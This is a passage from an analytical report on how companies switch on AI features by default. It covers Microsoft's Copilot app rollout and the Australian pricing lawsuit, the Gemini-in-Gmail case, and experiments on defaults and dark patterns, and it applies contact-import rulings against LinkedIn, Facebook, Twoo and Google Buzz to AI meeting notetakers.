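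In every version, the app installs unless an administrator opts out. The September version listed the Microsoft 365 Apps admin center as the place to do this. The June 15 version still mentions opting out but no longer includes the location. In that version, Microsoft advises administrators to tell users about the app beforehand "to avoid surprises and improve adoption", but doesn't suggest asking users whether they want it.

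### Who can refuse it

An administrator can prevent the installation by following these steps, which come from Microsoft's deployment guide:

1. Sign in to the Microsoft 365 Apps admin center.
2. Select "Customization", then "Device Configuration".
3. Open the "Modern Apps settings" tab and select the Microsoft 365 Copilot app.
4. Clear the box that enables automatic installation, and save.

Turning off the automatic installation takes a few minutes for someone who knows where to look. Microsoft warns administrators not to confuse the Microsoft 365 Apps admin center with the separate Microsoft 365 admin center. A Microsoft employee explained in an online discussion that the setting covers the whole organization, so staff who look after computers may have to ask another team to change it. One administrator in the discussion had already turned the installation off until the IT staff understood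 it better.

Turning off Copilot in Word or Excel does not stop the Copilot app from being installed. Windows Latest (2026) describes a setting that disables the Office features that analyze a document's content, including Copilot, and says the app's installation has a separate opt-out. An administrator who had decided against Copilot in Office could therefore still find the app in the Start menu.

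Microsoft installs the Copilot app only on computers that get new Office features monthly or as soon as they are ready, not on those that get them twice a year. Some organizations had chosen the slower schedule for stability, and so avoided the app without deciding anything about Copilot.

The worker cannot refuse the app in advance. It installs in the background up to seven days after an Office update. It installs for the whole computer rather than for one person, so if one person sharing a computer already had the app, the others now get it too.

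Removing the Copilot app is much easier than leaving Read AI, because users don't have to delete an account or find a calendar permission. According to Microsoft, the automatic installation happens only once, so a user who uninstalls the app won't get it back that way. But users can uninstall it only if their employer lets them remove software, and an administrator can still reinstall it. The design relies on people not bothering to object, but it puts few obstacles in the way of those who do.

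On August 13, after the installation was due to finish in July, Microsoft (2026) announced that the app would become a single app for personal and work accounts, renamed Microsoft Copilot. Administrators could test the new version on selected computers from August 18, before a wider release in mid-September. Microsoft told organizations that they needed to do nothing if they didn't want to test it early, but this let them decline only the test. Microsoft also says that most of the updates happen automatically, so a worker who got the first app by default was due to get its successor by default too.

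*How to deploy the new Copilot desktop app to pilot users?* (Asböck, 2026) describes setting up the test on one computer. The new app replaced the old one only after Asböck removed a copy that had come from Microsoft's app store. The test version used the Edge browser's updater, which had no record of the store's copy. On a computer with no Copilot app, Microsoft's instructions required the administrator to force the installation, so the test did not override earlier refusals. Microsoft says organizations' existing policies will keep working in the new version, but administrators now have to know about the app store, the Office updates and the Edge updater to be sure how Copilot reaches a computer.

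In August, Microsoft said that two older controls would stop restricting Copilot Chat in its mobile app, with the change due to finish by late September. The company said this would make access consistent for people who were already allowed to use Copilot Chat elsewhere. That is reasonable if an administrator had left the old controls on by accident. But if an administrator had used them to keep Copilot Chat off phones, Microsoft would no longer enforce that decision.

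### The European exception

Microsoft never planned the automatic installation for customers in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Customers there cannot turn it on, but they can install the app in other ways, such as choosing groups of staff to receive it. An administrator therefore has to act to get the app in the EEA and to avoid it elsewhere, but does not have to ask the workers in either case.

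The exclusion depends on where the customer is based, not where the computer is. In Microsoft's own example, an American company's computer in France is eligible for the automatic installation, but a French company's computer in the United States is not. Two people in the same Paris office building could find different software in their Start menus because their employers are based in different countries.

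Microsoft gives no reason for the exclusion in the notice or in its answers to administrators. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot will be automatically installed on 365 Clients in October* (2025) attributes it to recent EU rulings. That is plausible, but it is the outlet's interpretation.

A technical obstacle seems unlikely, because the same app runs on the French company's computers once an administrator installs it. A legal concern is more likely, and Microsoft's lawyers could have worried about EU rules on competition, personal data or interface design. But the exclusion doesn't show which rule mattered, or whether any rule forbids the installation, since companies sometimes leave out a region to avoid a dispute they might have won. A country that copied one European law therefore could not be sure of getting the same exclusion.

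Microsoft sells the same subscription to European employers without adding the Copilot app automatically, and those who want it can still get it. This is evidence that Microsoft could leave the decision to administrators in Canada, as it does in France.

### Installed is not the same as used

Microsoft says it installs Copilot by default so that people "can easily discover" it. This reason has some merit, since many workers never look for tools that would help them. But an announcement with an install button would also help people discover the app, and it would leave a record of who chose to install it.

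Automatic installation leaves no such record. Suppose the app is installed in June on the computers of all 1,000 employees at a company. Over the summer 200 people open it, some by accident, and 50 still use it every week in September. Microsoft could truthfully report any of these three numbers, but only the last is much evidence that people want the app. None of the six versions of the notice gives a figure for installations or use, so it's impossible to tell from the rollout how many people chose Copilot.

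Read AI's sign-ups had a similar weakness, but someone had to click through a form to create an account, while an installation requires nothing from the worker. The study of Microsoft's engineers used a better measure because it counted people who opened Copilot CLI and kept using it.

The European exclusion would let Microsoft measure the effect of its default. It could compare how weekly use of Copilot changed after June 2026 at similar companies inside and outside the EEA. If use rose faster outside, the difference would be a rough estimate of how much automatic installation added. Some European administrators installed the app themselves, and Microsoft may have promoted Copilot differently in different countries, but the estimate would still be more informative than a count of computers.

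### Australia: a cheaper plan behind the cancel button

Microsoft also added Copilot to its home subscriptions and raised their prices. In Australia, the annual price of a Personal plan rose by 45%, from A$109 to A$159, and that of a Family plan rose by 29%, from A$139 to A$179. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled roughly 2.7 million subscribers.

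Microsoft sent two emails about the change to subscribers whose plans renewed automatically, and published a blog post. According to the ACCC, these gave the impression that people had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. A third choice, the Classic plan, kept the old features and price without Copilot. To find it, subscribers had to open their Microsoft account and select "Cancel subscription", which led to a page with the offer.

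The ACCC gives the example of a subscriber whose plan renewed on April 19, 2025. The first email, on January 9, announced the new price. The second, on April 13, said the subscriber would have to cancel at least two days before the renewal, which left about four days to do so. The emails gave fair warning of the price, but neither mentioned the Classic plan.

The cheaper Classic plan appeared during cancellation, which made it hardest to find for the people most likely to want it. Someone who needed Word every day but didn't want Copilot had good reason not to press "Cancel subscription". The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said that cancelling was "a decision many would not make lightly". The regulator itself relied heavily on reports from consumers to learn that the plan was offered there.

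The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the cheaper plan to keep more people on the expensive one. As Cass-Gottlieb explained in eWEEK's *Australia Targets Microsoft in Lawsuit Over AI-Related 365 Price Rises* (2025), the complaint is that people could not make an informed choice about the available plans. The ACCC does not object to Copilot or to the price rise. This case differs from the silent installation on work computers because subscribers knew that Copilot was coming, but they may have agreed to pay for it only because they thought they would otherwise lose Word.

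If all 2.7 million people had annual plans and renewed once at the higher price, they paid roughly A$108 million to A$135 million more than before, depending on how many had each plan. The loss from any deception would be smaller, because some people would have chosen Copilot anyway. The ACCC believes many would have picked the Classic plan, but it has not published an estimate. Microsoft must know how many people switched after seeing the offer, but that number would not show how many subscribers overall would have picked Classic, because those who switched had already started to cancel.

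The ACCC wants penalties, compensation for subscribers and orders against Microsoft. The maximum penalty for each breach is the largest of A$50 million, three times the benefit the company gained or, if the court can't work out the benefit, 30% of its adjusted turnover over the period of the breach. According to eWEEK, Microsoft initially said it was reviewing the claims in detail and that "consumer trust and transparency are top priorities". The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, so the allegations remain unproved.

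The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority opened a similar investigation on July 29, 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* that British customers moved to the more expensive plan at renewal unless they opted out. In the UK, a Personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without it.

Neither regulator is examining the app on work computers. The ACCC's case covers only the Personal and Family plans, and an employer that gets an unwanted app cannot point to a higher bill.

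### Gemini in Gmail, and the trouble with an off switch

Google's users couldn't cite a higher bill either. In *Thele v. Google*, their lawsuit over AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet, they say the company used to ask people to opt in to its assistant, Gemini, but turned it on by default in October 2025. They sued the next month, according to Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC*, and in January 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case. Google has denied wrongdoing.

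Judge Noel Wise dismissed the complaint on July 7, 2026, and gave the users 21 days to amend it, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). The complaint failed because the users had described what Gemini could read but not what it had read. For example, they had not noticed advertisements or suggestions based on their own messages. The judge therefore did not decide whether turning Gemini on by default was lawful or whether anyone had consented to it.

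In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, by contrast, a judge in the same federal district gave weight to what a company could do with recorded calls. The two decisions are compatible because ConverseNow's capabilities helped determine whether it counted as an outsider to the conversation, whereas Gemini's capabilities were not enough to show that it had harmed anyone. An Australian subscriber can prove an overcharge with a bank statement, but evidence of Gemini's actual use is hard for a user to get because Google runs the software and keeps the records.

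Wise also refused to consider an order against the feature, because the users could "eliminate any risk of future harm by disabling the feature", as quoted by Inside Class Actions. This reasoning makes sense for the people who sued, who clearly knew about the setting. It is less help to people who have never heard of it, and default-on features depend on such people. Once they learn enough to sue, they can also turn the feature off. The reasoning would be harder to apply to someone who writes to a Gmail user and cannot change that user's settings.

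The argument that users can turn an assistant off may also be harder to apply to children. *Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that parents have asked a federal court to order Gemini's removal from classroom products, which more than 150 million students use worldwide. If schools control the setting, Google can't easily argue that a student could have turned Gemini off.

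## Experiments on defaults, pressure and obstruction

The judge in *Thele v. Google* pointed out that users could turn Gemini off, and Microsoft told administrators that they could opt out of the Copilot app. Neither fact shows how many people would have chosen the feature if the company had asked them first. Researchers can answer that kind of question with experiments that give similar people different versions of the same choice. Most of these experiments concern subscriptions, cookie notices and similar consumer decisions, so applying their results to AI products at work takes some care.

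### Pressure on people who say no

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered nearly 2,000 American adults an identity theft protection plan at the end of what looked like a survey about privacy. The plan was free for six months and then had a monthly charge. Participants learned only afterwards that it was fictional. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the offer.

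The control group saw buttons to accept or decline. In the mild version, the first screen recommended accepting, and the only alternative was "other options." Anyone who chose that then had to select a statement saying they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version added several screens about identity theft, each with a countdown people had to wait out, and then a confusingly worded question about whether they really wanted to decline.

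About 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of people put under mild pressure and 42% of those put under aggressive pressure. Since every group was offered the same plan, roughly three-quarters of the acceptances in the aggressive group came from the pressure. But nobody paid a bill, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would have canceled when the free period ended.

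The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one did not. A company could therefore more than double its sign-ups with mild pressure and draw few complaints. That is a problem for agencies that depend on consumers' reports, as the ACCC did with Microsoft. Less educated participants were also more susceptible to the mild version, so the people it affected most may not be the ones who write to regulators.

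In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested individual tactics and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked particularly well. Of these, hidden information is the closest to Brewer's complaint that Otter did not tell people in the meeting that it used their words for training. Unlike Brewer, however, the participants in the experiment had a button to press and could have looked for the missing details first.

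### Moving the refusal button

Obstruction can be as small as one extra click. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues paid 40 people $50 each to install a browser extension that added cookie notices to the websites they visited in daily life. Participants knew they might see the notices and were told to answer according to their own preferences. Each person saw each of eight designs four times, so the researchers could compare that person's answers across designs.

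| Change to the notice's first page | Change in the share of notices accepted |
|---|---|
| Remove "reject all" from a notice that blocks the website | Up 22.0 percentage points |
| Remove "reject all" from a banner that does not block it | Up 23.1 points |
| Add a list of purposes for the data | Down 8.8 points |
| Add a list of companies receiving the data | Down 20.0 points |
| Add both lists | Down 11.9 points |

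People could still refuse without the "reject all" button, but they had to open another page first. About 93% of interactions went no further than the first page, and Nouwens and colleagues concluded that anything people have to click to reach "might as well not exist". That is a little too strong, since some participants did look further. An administrator whose job includes managing software is also more likely to search the settings than someone trying to read a web page. But the result is a bad sign for safeguards that account holders have to find and turn on, such as Otter's advance notice.

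The 22-point figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 29 points. It comes from repeated answers by the same 40 people, most of them young and university-educated, whom the researchers recruited mainly through a computer science mailing list. All lived in the United States, because real European cookie notices would have interfered with the experimental ones. Nouwens and colleagues reasonably suggest that these participants should be better than average at handling consent notices. Effects in larger studies were in the same direction. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on European data protection law, describes experiments with more than 80,000 users in which highlighting and preselecting an option had relatively large effects.

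In the first experiment in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021), by contrast, most participants accepted cookies whatever the design, so pushing them toward acceptance made little difference. The researchers then reversed the tactics to favor privacy, and defaults and obstruction led more people to refuse. This suggests that many participants were clicking out of habit rather than because they wanted the cookies, and would have gone along with whatever the design made easiest.

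After the cookie experiment, Nouwens and colleagues showed participants a chart of their own answers. Eleven participants disagreed to some degree that these answers matched their ideal settings. Some felt that a notice had "forced them to accept" even though they could have refused on the second page. Microsoft's Australian subscribers were in a similar position.

### How large is the effect of a default?

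There is much more evidence on defaults. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Every study compared an opt-in choice, where people had to act to get something, with an opt-out choice, where they had to act to avoid it. On average, the two groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). In the studies of yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points.

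Individual results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default significantly reduced the share of people who chose the option. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimated that about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices. Read AI or Otter might therefore gain much more or much less than the 27-point average from turning on auto-join by default.

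Published studies may also exaggerate an effect if researchers tend not to publish disappointing results. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found that studies with larger effects seemed to be missing instead. Filling the apparent gap would raise the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. They suggest researchers may not bother to report another confirmation of a well-known effect, but warn that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much.

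A later dispute has cast doubt on nudges in general. Nudges are changes to how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. Mertens and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.43 across many kinds of nudge. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues re-analyzed those studies and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). The team's corrected average was 0.04, and another team's was −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

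Those figures don't show that defaults have no effect, because Maier and colleagues corrected the wider collection of nudges, not the 58 default comparisons. PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022) reports that they found evidence specifically against nudges that give people information or assistance, and a default does neither. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that an average across such different studies is meaningless, whether corrected or not. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that the differences between studies were an important issue. The objection also applies to the average for defaults, although those studies all tested the same kind of change. The default studies support the claim that defaults often have a substantial effect much better than they support any single estimate of its size.

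### Why people stay with a default

The most obvious reason people keep a default is effort, because changing a setting takes time. People may also read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it, which researchers call *endorsement*. A third mechanism is *endowment*, in which people treat the default as something they already have and judge the alternatives by what they would lose.

Jachimowicz and colleagues asked two trained raters to judge how strongly each study's design drew on these mechanisms. Defaults had larger effects when the design suggested endorsement or endowment. The effort scores were not significantly related to the size of the effect, but few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Real organizations do vary this, as when Chile let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, then later required a notarized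 statement. The cookie experiment is better evidence on effort because the researchers moved the refusal option and kept the rest of the notice similar.

People may also stay with a default because they are not paying attention. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments that varied how long people had to decide. Defaults had a larger effect when people had little time, and little or no effect when they had more. If this holds for software, a notetaker's set-up screen will influence a worker most when a call is about to start, or when the worker only wants to read a colleague's summary. The same worker might answer differently if asked a day later.

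An employee who finds the Copilot app in the Start menu may take its presence as the employer's endorsement, even though the administrator may only have missed Microsoft's notice. The same can happen in a meeting, where only the account holder sees the settings.

| Mechanism | Effect on the account holder | Effect on someone who sees the notetaker in a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Finding and changing the setting takes time | Objecting means interrupting the meeting |
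| Endorsement | The setting looks like the company's recommendation | The notetaker looks as if the host or employer approved it |
| Endowment | Turning off auto-join feels like giving something up | Recording seems to be how these meetings already work |
| Inattention | The account holder clicks through set-up | The participant is listening and misses the notice |

The last column is an inference from the experiments, which tested people making choices on their own screens. Objecting to a notetaker in front of colleagues is also socially harder than rejecting cookies.

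None of these mechanisms applies to someone who doesn't know about the recording, such as a person talking to a Granola user who has left the notices off, because that person has no decision for the default to influence. The Ontario patients whose cases the doctors discussed were even further from any decision. A default affects these people only by changing what the account holder does.

One account holder's inattention can affect many non-users. Suppose Maria's company has 100 notetaker accounts, and 40 of their owners would turn on auto-join if it were off by default. If having it on by default adds 27 percentage points, 67 accounts will have it. If each of those notetakers attends five meetings a week with four other people in each, the default adds 135 recorded meetings a week. Counting people once for each meeting, that is 540 more instances of someone being recorded because of a setting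 they never saw.

The default could also determine whether the product spreads by itself. If only accounts with auto-join expose new people to the notetaker, raising their share from 40% to 67% multiplies the reproduction number, R, by about 1.7. A notetaker with an R of 0.8 would die out with the default off. Turning the default on would raise R to 1.34, and by the same equation as before, the notetaker would eventually reach about 46% of the company if it took off.

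### How AI features push themselves forward

*Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) is the most relevant collection of AI designs, though it is a catalog rather than an experiment. It contains 90 examples of AI-related changes in 53 software and app interfaces, gathered over four months from September 2024. It includes only products that had existed without generative AI. The changes differ in how much choice they leave the user.

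Some designs only make AI hard to overlook. In the note-taking app Notion, AI features took up nearly a third of one toolbar, and pressing the space bar could open the assistant by accident. Other features were on from the start. The exercise-tracking app Strava added AI comments to people's activities without offering a way to turn them off, and YouTube began dubbing videos automatically. AI features could also be harder to remove than anything else in the same menu. Snapchat kept its AI assistant above users' conversations with friends and did not let them remove it. Notion's new databases came with an AI summary field that users could "ignore" but not delete, though they could delete the other fields.

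Beignon and colleagues deliberately give no percentages for these tactics. They found their examples in software they used themselves, on social media, through friends and colleagues, and through open calls on the social network Mastodon. People who answer such a call send in pop-ups that annoyed them, not apps that quietly added an AI feature and left it off. Nobody counted the apps that don't use these tactics, so the 53 interfaces can't show how common the tactics are. One good example is still enough to establish that a tactic exists, and the interfaces also show how the tactics work.

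Nouwens and colleagues could measure how common particular cookie notice designs were because they started with a defined list, the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK. Their software found readable notices from the five leading suppliers on 680 of them. Only 12.6% of those sites made rejecting everything as easy as accepting it, and 56.2% had pre-ticked boxes. A researcher could apply the same method to AI features by opening a new account on each of the 500 most used workplace products and recording which AI features were on and how many clicks it took to turn them off.

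Beignon and colleagues also say that these designs are not exactly deceptive, because users generally know they are using AI. They object that companies impose the features on people who have little power to refuse, and their main concern is the environmental cost. They are therefore more critical of a prominent AI button than someone interested only in consent would be. Such a button, however annoying, does nothing until a person chooses to press it, unlike Strava's comments, which appeared without users being asked.

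There is some direct evidence that obstruction works on users of AI products. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) reviews 27 articles, including one on an earlier version of ChatGPT. Users who didn't want OpenAI to train on their conversations had to give up their chat history or find an opt-out request hidden in an FAQ page. None of the participants found the request. There was no comparison group with an easy opt-out, so the result doesn't show how many people would have used one.

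### Testing consent to a notetaker

People's willingness to be recorded seems to depend on the conditions. In *AutoMeet* (2025), Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado built a trial tool that summarized meetings, let developers in automotive engineering departments try it, and received 42 survey replies. The survey asked whether people would agree to be recorded if the organization deleted the recordings after processing and used them for nothing else. The average answer was 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no).

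Otter and Fireflies do not offer people in a meeting those terms, so the result is not evidence that they would agree to either product. Twelve respondents also raised concerns about personal or confidential information, and four said recording would inhibit open discussion. Respondents rated an easy way to start and stop recording as the most important of four proposed privacy features. However, they were answering a survey, without a manager waiting to start a notetaker.

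None of these studies varied a notetaker's defaults inside an organization. Aral and Walker randomized the messages that a Facebook app could send, but their users were not colleagues and the app did not record anyone. A trial of notetaker defaults would need to measure what account holders do with the settings and whether other people in the meeting feel able to refuse.

A large employer that already planned to introduce a notetaker could run this experiment. The researchers would randomly assign whole teams, because one person's settings affect everyone in a meeting. Half the teams would start with auto-join on and half with it off. Separately, half could object to a recording by typing in the meeting chat, as Read AI allows, and half could use a private link sent the day before, without anyone learning who had used it. Everyone would know about the notetaker and could stop it, because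 secretly recording people for research would be unethical. Meetings that mixed teams would use the more cautious settings, and the researchers would analyze them separately.

A sample of about 760 people could be enough to compare the two ways of objecting. Suppose 3% of people object in the chat and 10% through the private link, and each team has 20 people whose behavior is mildly similar (a correlation of 0.05). By a standard calculation, about 19 teams for each way of objecting would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same teams could be used to test auto-join, as long as the two settings don't strongly affect each other. Measuring whether one team's notetaker spreads to the next would take more teams, because each chain of recruits counts as roughly one observation.

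The researchers could measure how many recordings the default added by counting the recorded meetings. To find out whether people wanted those recordings, they would also need to count how many account holders opened the notes three months later, and ask everyone else in a confidential survey whether they had wanted to be recorded. If many more people objected through the private link than in the chat, silence in an ordinary meeting would be weak evidence of consent. If the two rates were similar and the survey results were consistent with them, critics would be underrating Read AI's typed opt-out.

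## LinkedIn, Facebook, Twoo and Google Buzz: enrolling people through their contacts

Social networks were emailing non-users in their members' names long before notetakers did. LinkedIn, Facebook and Twoo, a site for meeting new people, invited members to import their address books and then emailed the people in them. Google instead launched its social network, Buzz, inside Gmail in 2010. Courts and regulators in the United States, Germany and Belgium had to decide whose agreement these companies needed, and whether the member or the company was responsible for the invitations.

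### LinkedIn's reminders

Nine LinkedIn members sued the company in September 2013 over emails it had sent to their contacts. In *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2014), Judge Lucy Koh went through the sign-up process screen by screen. LinkedIn encouraged new members to grow their network and promised, "We will not store your password or email anyone without your permission." Google then asked members with a Gmail address to allow access to their contacts, on a screen with equally prominent "Allow" and "No thanks" buttons. A later page listed the contacts who were not on LinkedIn, and LinkedIn had already ticked every one. In the example before the court, the page showed "1132 Selected".

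If the member pressed "Add to Network", LinkedIn emailed all the selected people in the member's name. It sent a reminder to anyone who had not joined after a week, and a second reminder a week later. According to the lawsuit, members could stop the reminders only by finding each invitation in their account and withdrawing it.

Koh decided that the members had agreed to let LinkedIn collect the addresses and send the first invitation. LinkedIn had told them what it was about to do and had let them skip the step. But the screens did not mention reminders, and a reasonable person could have thought that further emails would need further permission, especially after reading LinkedIn's promise. She let the members go ahead with their claim that LinkedIn had used their names commercially without consent, but only for the reminders.

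LinkedIn argued that the reminders did no additional harm because they were so similar to the invitation. Koh replied that the reminders went only to people who had already ignored at least one email. Those people might decide the member was a spammer or couldn't take a hint, which could hurt the member professionally.

In a second order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, also titled *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation*, Koh considered who had written the reminders. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. LinkedIn claimed this protection because the members had supplied their names and contacts and approved the first invitation. The members answered that LinkedIn had written and designed the reminders, decided when to send them and let nobody edit them. Koh found it plausible that LinkedIn was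 at least partly the author, so Section 230 did not end the case. She also found it plausible that the reminders were misleading advertisements.

The members quoted a former head of growth at LinkedIn, who said that in the early days people received an average of about 3.2 emails before they signed up. An invitation and two reminders come close to that number. The figure suggests that many people who ignore a first email respond to a later one, which would help a notetaker that keeps emailing the same colleagues. However, the average covers only people who eventually joined, so it doesn't measure how many others got three emails they never wanted.

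Both orders concerned the pleadings, as Judge Lee's Otter ruling did, and LinkedIn settled before trial. In *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2016), Koh approved a payment of $13 million for a class of about 20.8 million members, or about 63 cents each before legal fees, although only those who filed a claim could collect. LinkedIn also began telling members that it would send "up to two reminders", and stopped the reminders if a member withdrew the invitation. It still selected every contact automatically, but now told members so and let them deselect them all with one checkbox.

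All these changes were for the members whose names appeared on the emails. The claim was about the use of those names, so Koh never had to decide whether the recipients had agreed to anything.

### Facebook as the advertiser

German law generally treats advertising by email as unreasonable harassment unless the recipient has expressly agreed to it beforehand. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) sued Facebook over Friend Finder, an address book import tool that Facebook introduced in 2010. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against Facebook in January 2016 (case I ZR 65/14). In *Landmark judgment of the German Federal Court of Justice (BGH)*, vzbv (2016) reports that the court broadly confirmed a 2014 decision by a Berlin appeal court.

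A member pressed a button to send Facebook's emails, and the emails named the member as the sender. The Berlin court still attributed the advertising to Facebook rather than the member, according to a summary of its reasoning by vzbv (2014). Facebook had built the function that produced the emails so that members would recommend Facebook.

The Federal Court of Justice also found that Facebook had misled members during registration about how it would use their imported contacts, as the law firm Noerr explains in *German Federal Court of Justice* (2016). Members could think that the tool only looked for friends who were already on Facebook, when it also contacted people who were not. The Berlin court gave weight to this deception when it assessed the emails, so it is somewhat unclear how German courts would treat a tool whose users know exactly whom they are inviting. But a clearer explanation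 to members, which was most of what LinkedIn's members obtained, would not mean that the recipients had agreed to be contacted.

### Twoo and the address book

The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Decision on the merits 25/2020 of May 14th 2020* (2020) is the most detailed of these rulings on the rights of non-users. The published version does not name the company, but the law firm Osborne Clarke (2020) identifies it as Twoo. The authority applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

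Twoo let members import their contacts from services such as Gmail and Outlook. It stored the whole address book on its servers, and members then chose whom to invite. Until July 2019, Twoo ticked every name by default. Recipients got an email announcing a message from the member, with one button to "Register and reply" and another only to read the message.

Twoo argued that the member's consent was enough because the contacts in an address book belonged "in the first place" to the member. The authority found that members could not consent for their contacts. Under the GDPR, only the person whose data a company uses can consent to that use, unless a parent or legal representative acts for them.

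Twoo also could not avoid responsibility by describing the invitation as a private message. The GDPR exempts people who handle data for purely personal reasons, such as keeping their friends' addresses, but that exemption could protect only the member, not the company that provided the service. Twoo was legally responsible for the addresses and the invitation emails because it had decided why it stored the addresses and how long it kept them.

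A company can sometimes use people's data without their consent if it has a *legitimate interest*. The authority applied three tests:

1. The company must have a real and lawful purpose. Twoo passed, because it wanted to help members find and invite people they knew.
2. It must need the data for that purpose. Twoo failed because it kept more data, and for longer, than it needed to find contacts who were already members.
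3. Its interest must not be outweighed by the rights of the people concerned. Twoo failed this test too.

The authority would have accepted a procedure called *compare and forget*. Twoo could have briefly checked a member's address book against its list of members, shown the member which contacts had already joined, and immediately deleted everyone else's details. Instead, it kept non-users' details while the member's contacts stayed synchronized, and for up to three months after an account closed.

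Twoo could not solve the problem by emailing people for their consent, because sending that email would already use their data. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), in *Tell a friend but only with your friends consent*, objects that this puts platforms in a "near-impossible situation". That is true of invitations the platform sends, but the authority pointed out that members could still invite their friends through other services that the friends already used, such as email. A member who writes to three friends has to choose them and decide that the message is worth sending. Twoo would lose the ease of automatic invitations, which Aral and Walker's Facebook trial suggests is very valuable to a company.

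Twoo also warned that the authority's reasoning would threaten ordinary services such as Gmail, WhatsApp and airline check-in, where people routinely enter someone else's details. The authority replied that those services also needed a legal basis, but that their practices were outside the case. A stronger answer would have been that an airline needs a passenger's name to let them fly, whereas Twoo did not need to store non-users' addresses to connect its existing members.

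The decision also conflicts with Koh's view of pre-ticked boxes. She treated a member who continued past 1,132 selected names as having agreed to invite them. The Belgian authority held that a member who left Twoo's boxes ticked had not validly consented, even to emails to people already on Twoo. It had no objection to those emails once Twoo stopped ticking the boxes.

The authority fined Twoo €50,000, based on 0.5% of annual turnover. Twoo had 4.5 million active users a month, so the fine was about one cent per user. That was too small to deter a large company, but the authority's reasoning carries some weight outside Belgium because authorities in 16 other countries had declared an interest in the case and none formally objected to the revised draft decision. Twoo had stopped sending invitation emails that February, three months before the decision.

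### Google Buzz and people who said no

According to Winston & Strawn's *FTC Announces Settlement With Google Over Buzz Social Network Privacy Concerns* (2011), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Google led Gmail users to believe they could choose whether to join Buzz, but enrolled them in some features even if they declined. The FTC also alleged that turning Buzz off did not fully remove them, and that Google had not adequately told people who joined that Buzz would, by default, reveal whom they emailed most.

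Google settled without a trial. The FTC's order barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a comprehensive privacy program. If a product change meant sharing people's information with third parties in new ways, Google had to get their consent first, as the law firm Hunton explains in *Google settles FTC deceptive privacy practice charges regarding Google Buzz*. According to the FTC, independent auditors would check the company's privacy practices every two years for 20 years.

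The FTC argued that Google had deceived people and broken its own promises, so the case is less useful against a company that never promises a choice. The order's consent requirement covers new sharing with third parties, not every new feature. The order runs for 20 years, into 2031, but it might not have stopped Google from turning on Gemini in Gmail by default in 2025, because an assistant can read a person's email without Google sharing it with another company.

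The Google Buzz case is more relevant to people who get a notetaker account without clearly choosing to join, as some Read AI users at UT Dallas seem to have done. The FTC has already treated it as deception for a company to tell people they can decline and then enroll them anyway.

### Applying the decisions to a meeting summary

A notetaker that emails a summary after a meeting, as Read AI does with its reports, does much the same thing as Twoo, though the email is easier to justify.

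| | Twoo's invitation | Read AI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the address | The member's address book | The calendar invitation |
| Choice of recipients | The member chose from a list, which Twoo had ticked in advance until July 2019 | The account holder's sharing settings apply to each meeting |
| Author of the email | Twoo, though the member could edit the text first | Read AI's software |
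| Content apart from the sign-up | A message from the member | Notes from a meeting to which the recipient was invited |

In 2009, European privacy regulators set out four conditions for treating an invitation as a personal message from the user rather than the platform's advertising. The platform must not pressure the sender or the recipient, and it must not choose the recipients. It must clearly identify the sender, and the sender must know everything the message says.

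An automatic summary can't easily meet the last condition. Maria doesn't know what her notetaker wrote about a meeting she skipped until everyone else gets the email. The homeowners' association member whose Read AI account sent neighbors a summary was in the same position. Asking Maria to read and approve each summary would meet the condition but remove much of the convenience of an automatic notetaker. Even then, the Belgian Data Protection Authority thought the GDPR did not let platforms rely on these conditions when they email non-users.

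The notetaker's maker has a better argument than Twoo under the legitimate interest tests, which depend partly on whether people could reasonably expect a company to use their data this way. People who attend a meeting often expect to get the minutes, whereas someone in a friend's address book has no reason to expect an email from Twoo. The argument is weaker for someone who, like the Ontario physician, was just never removed from an old invitation.

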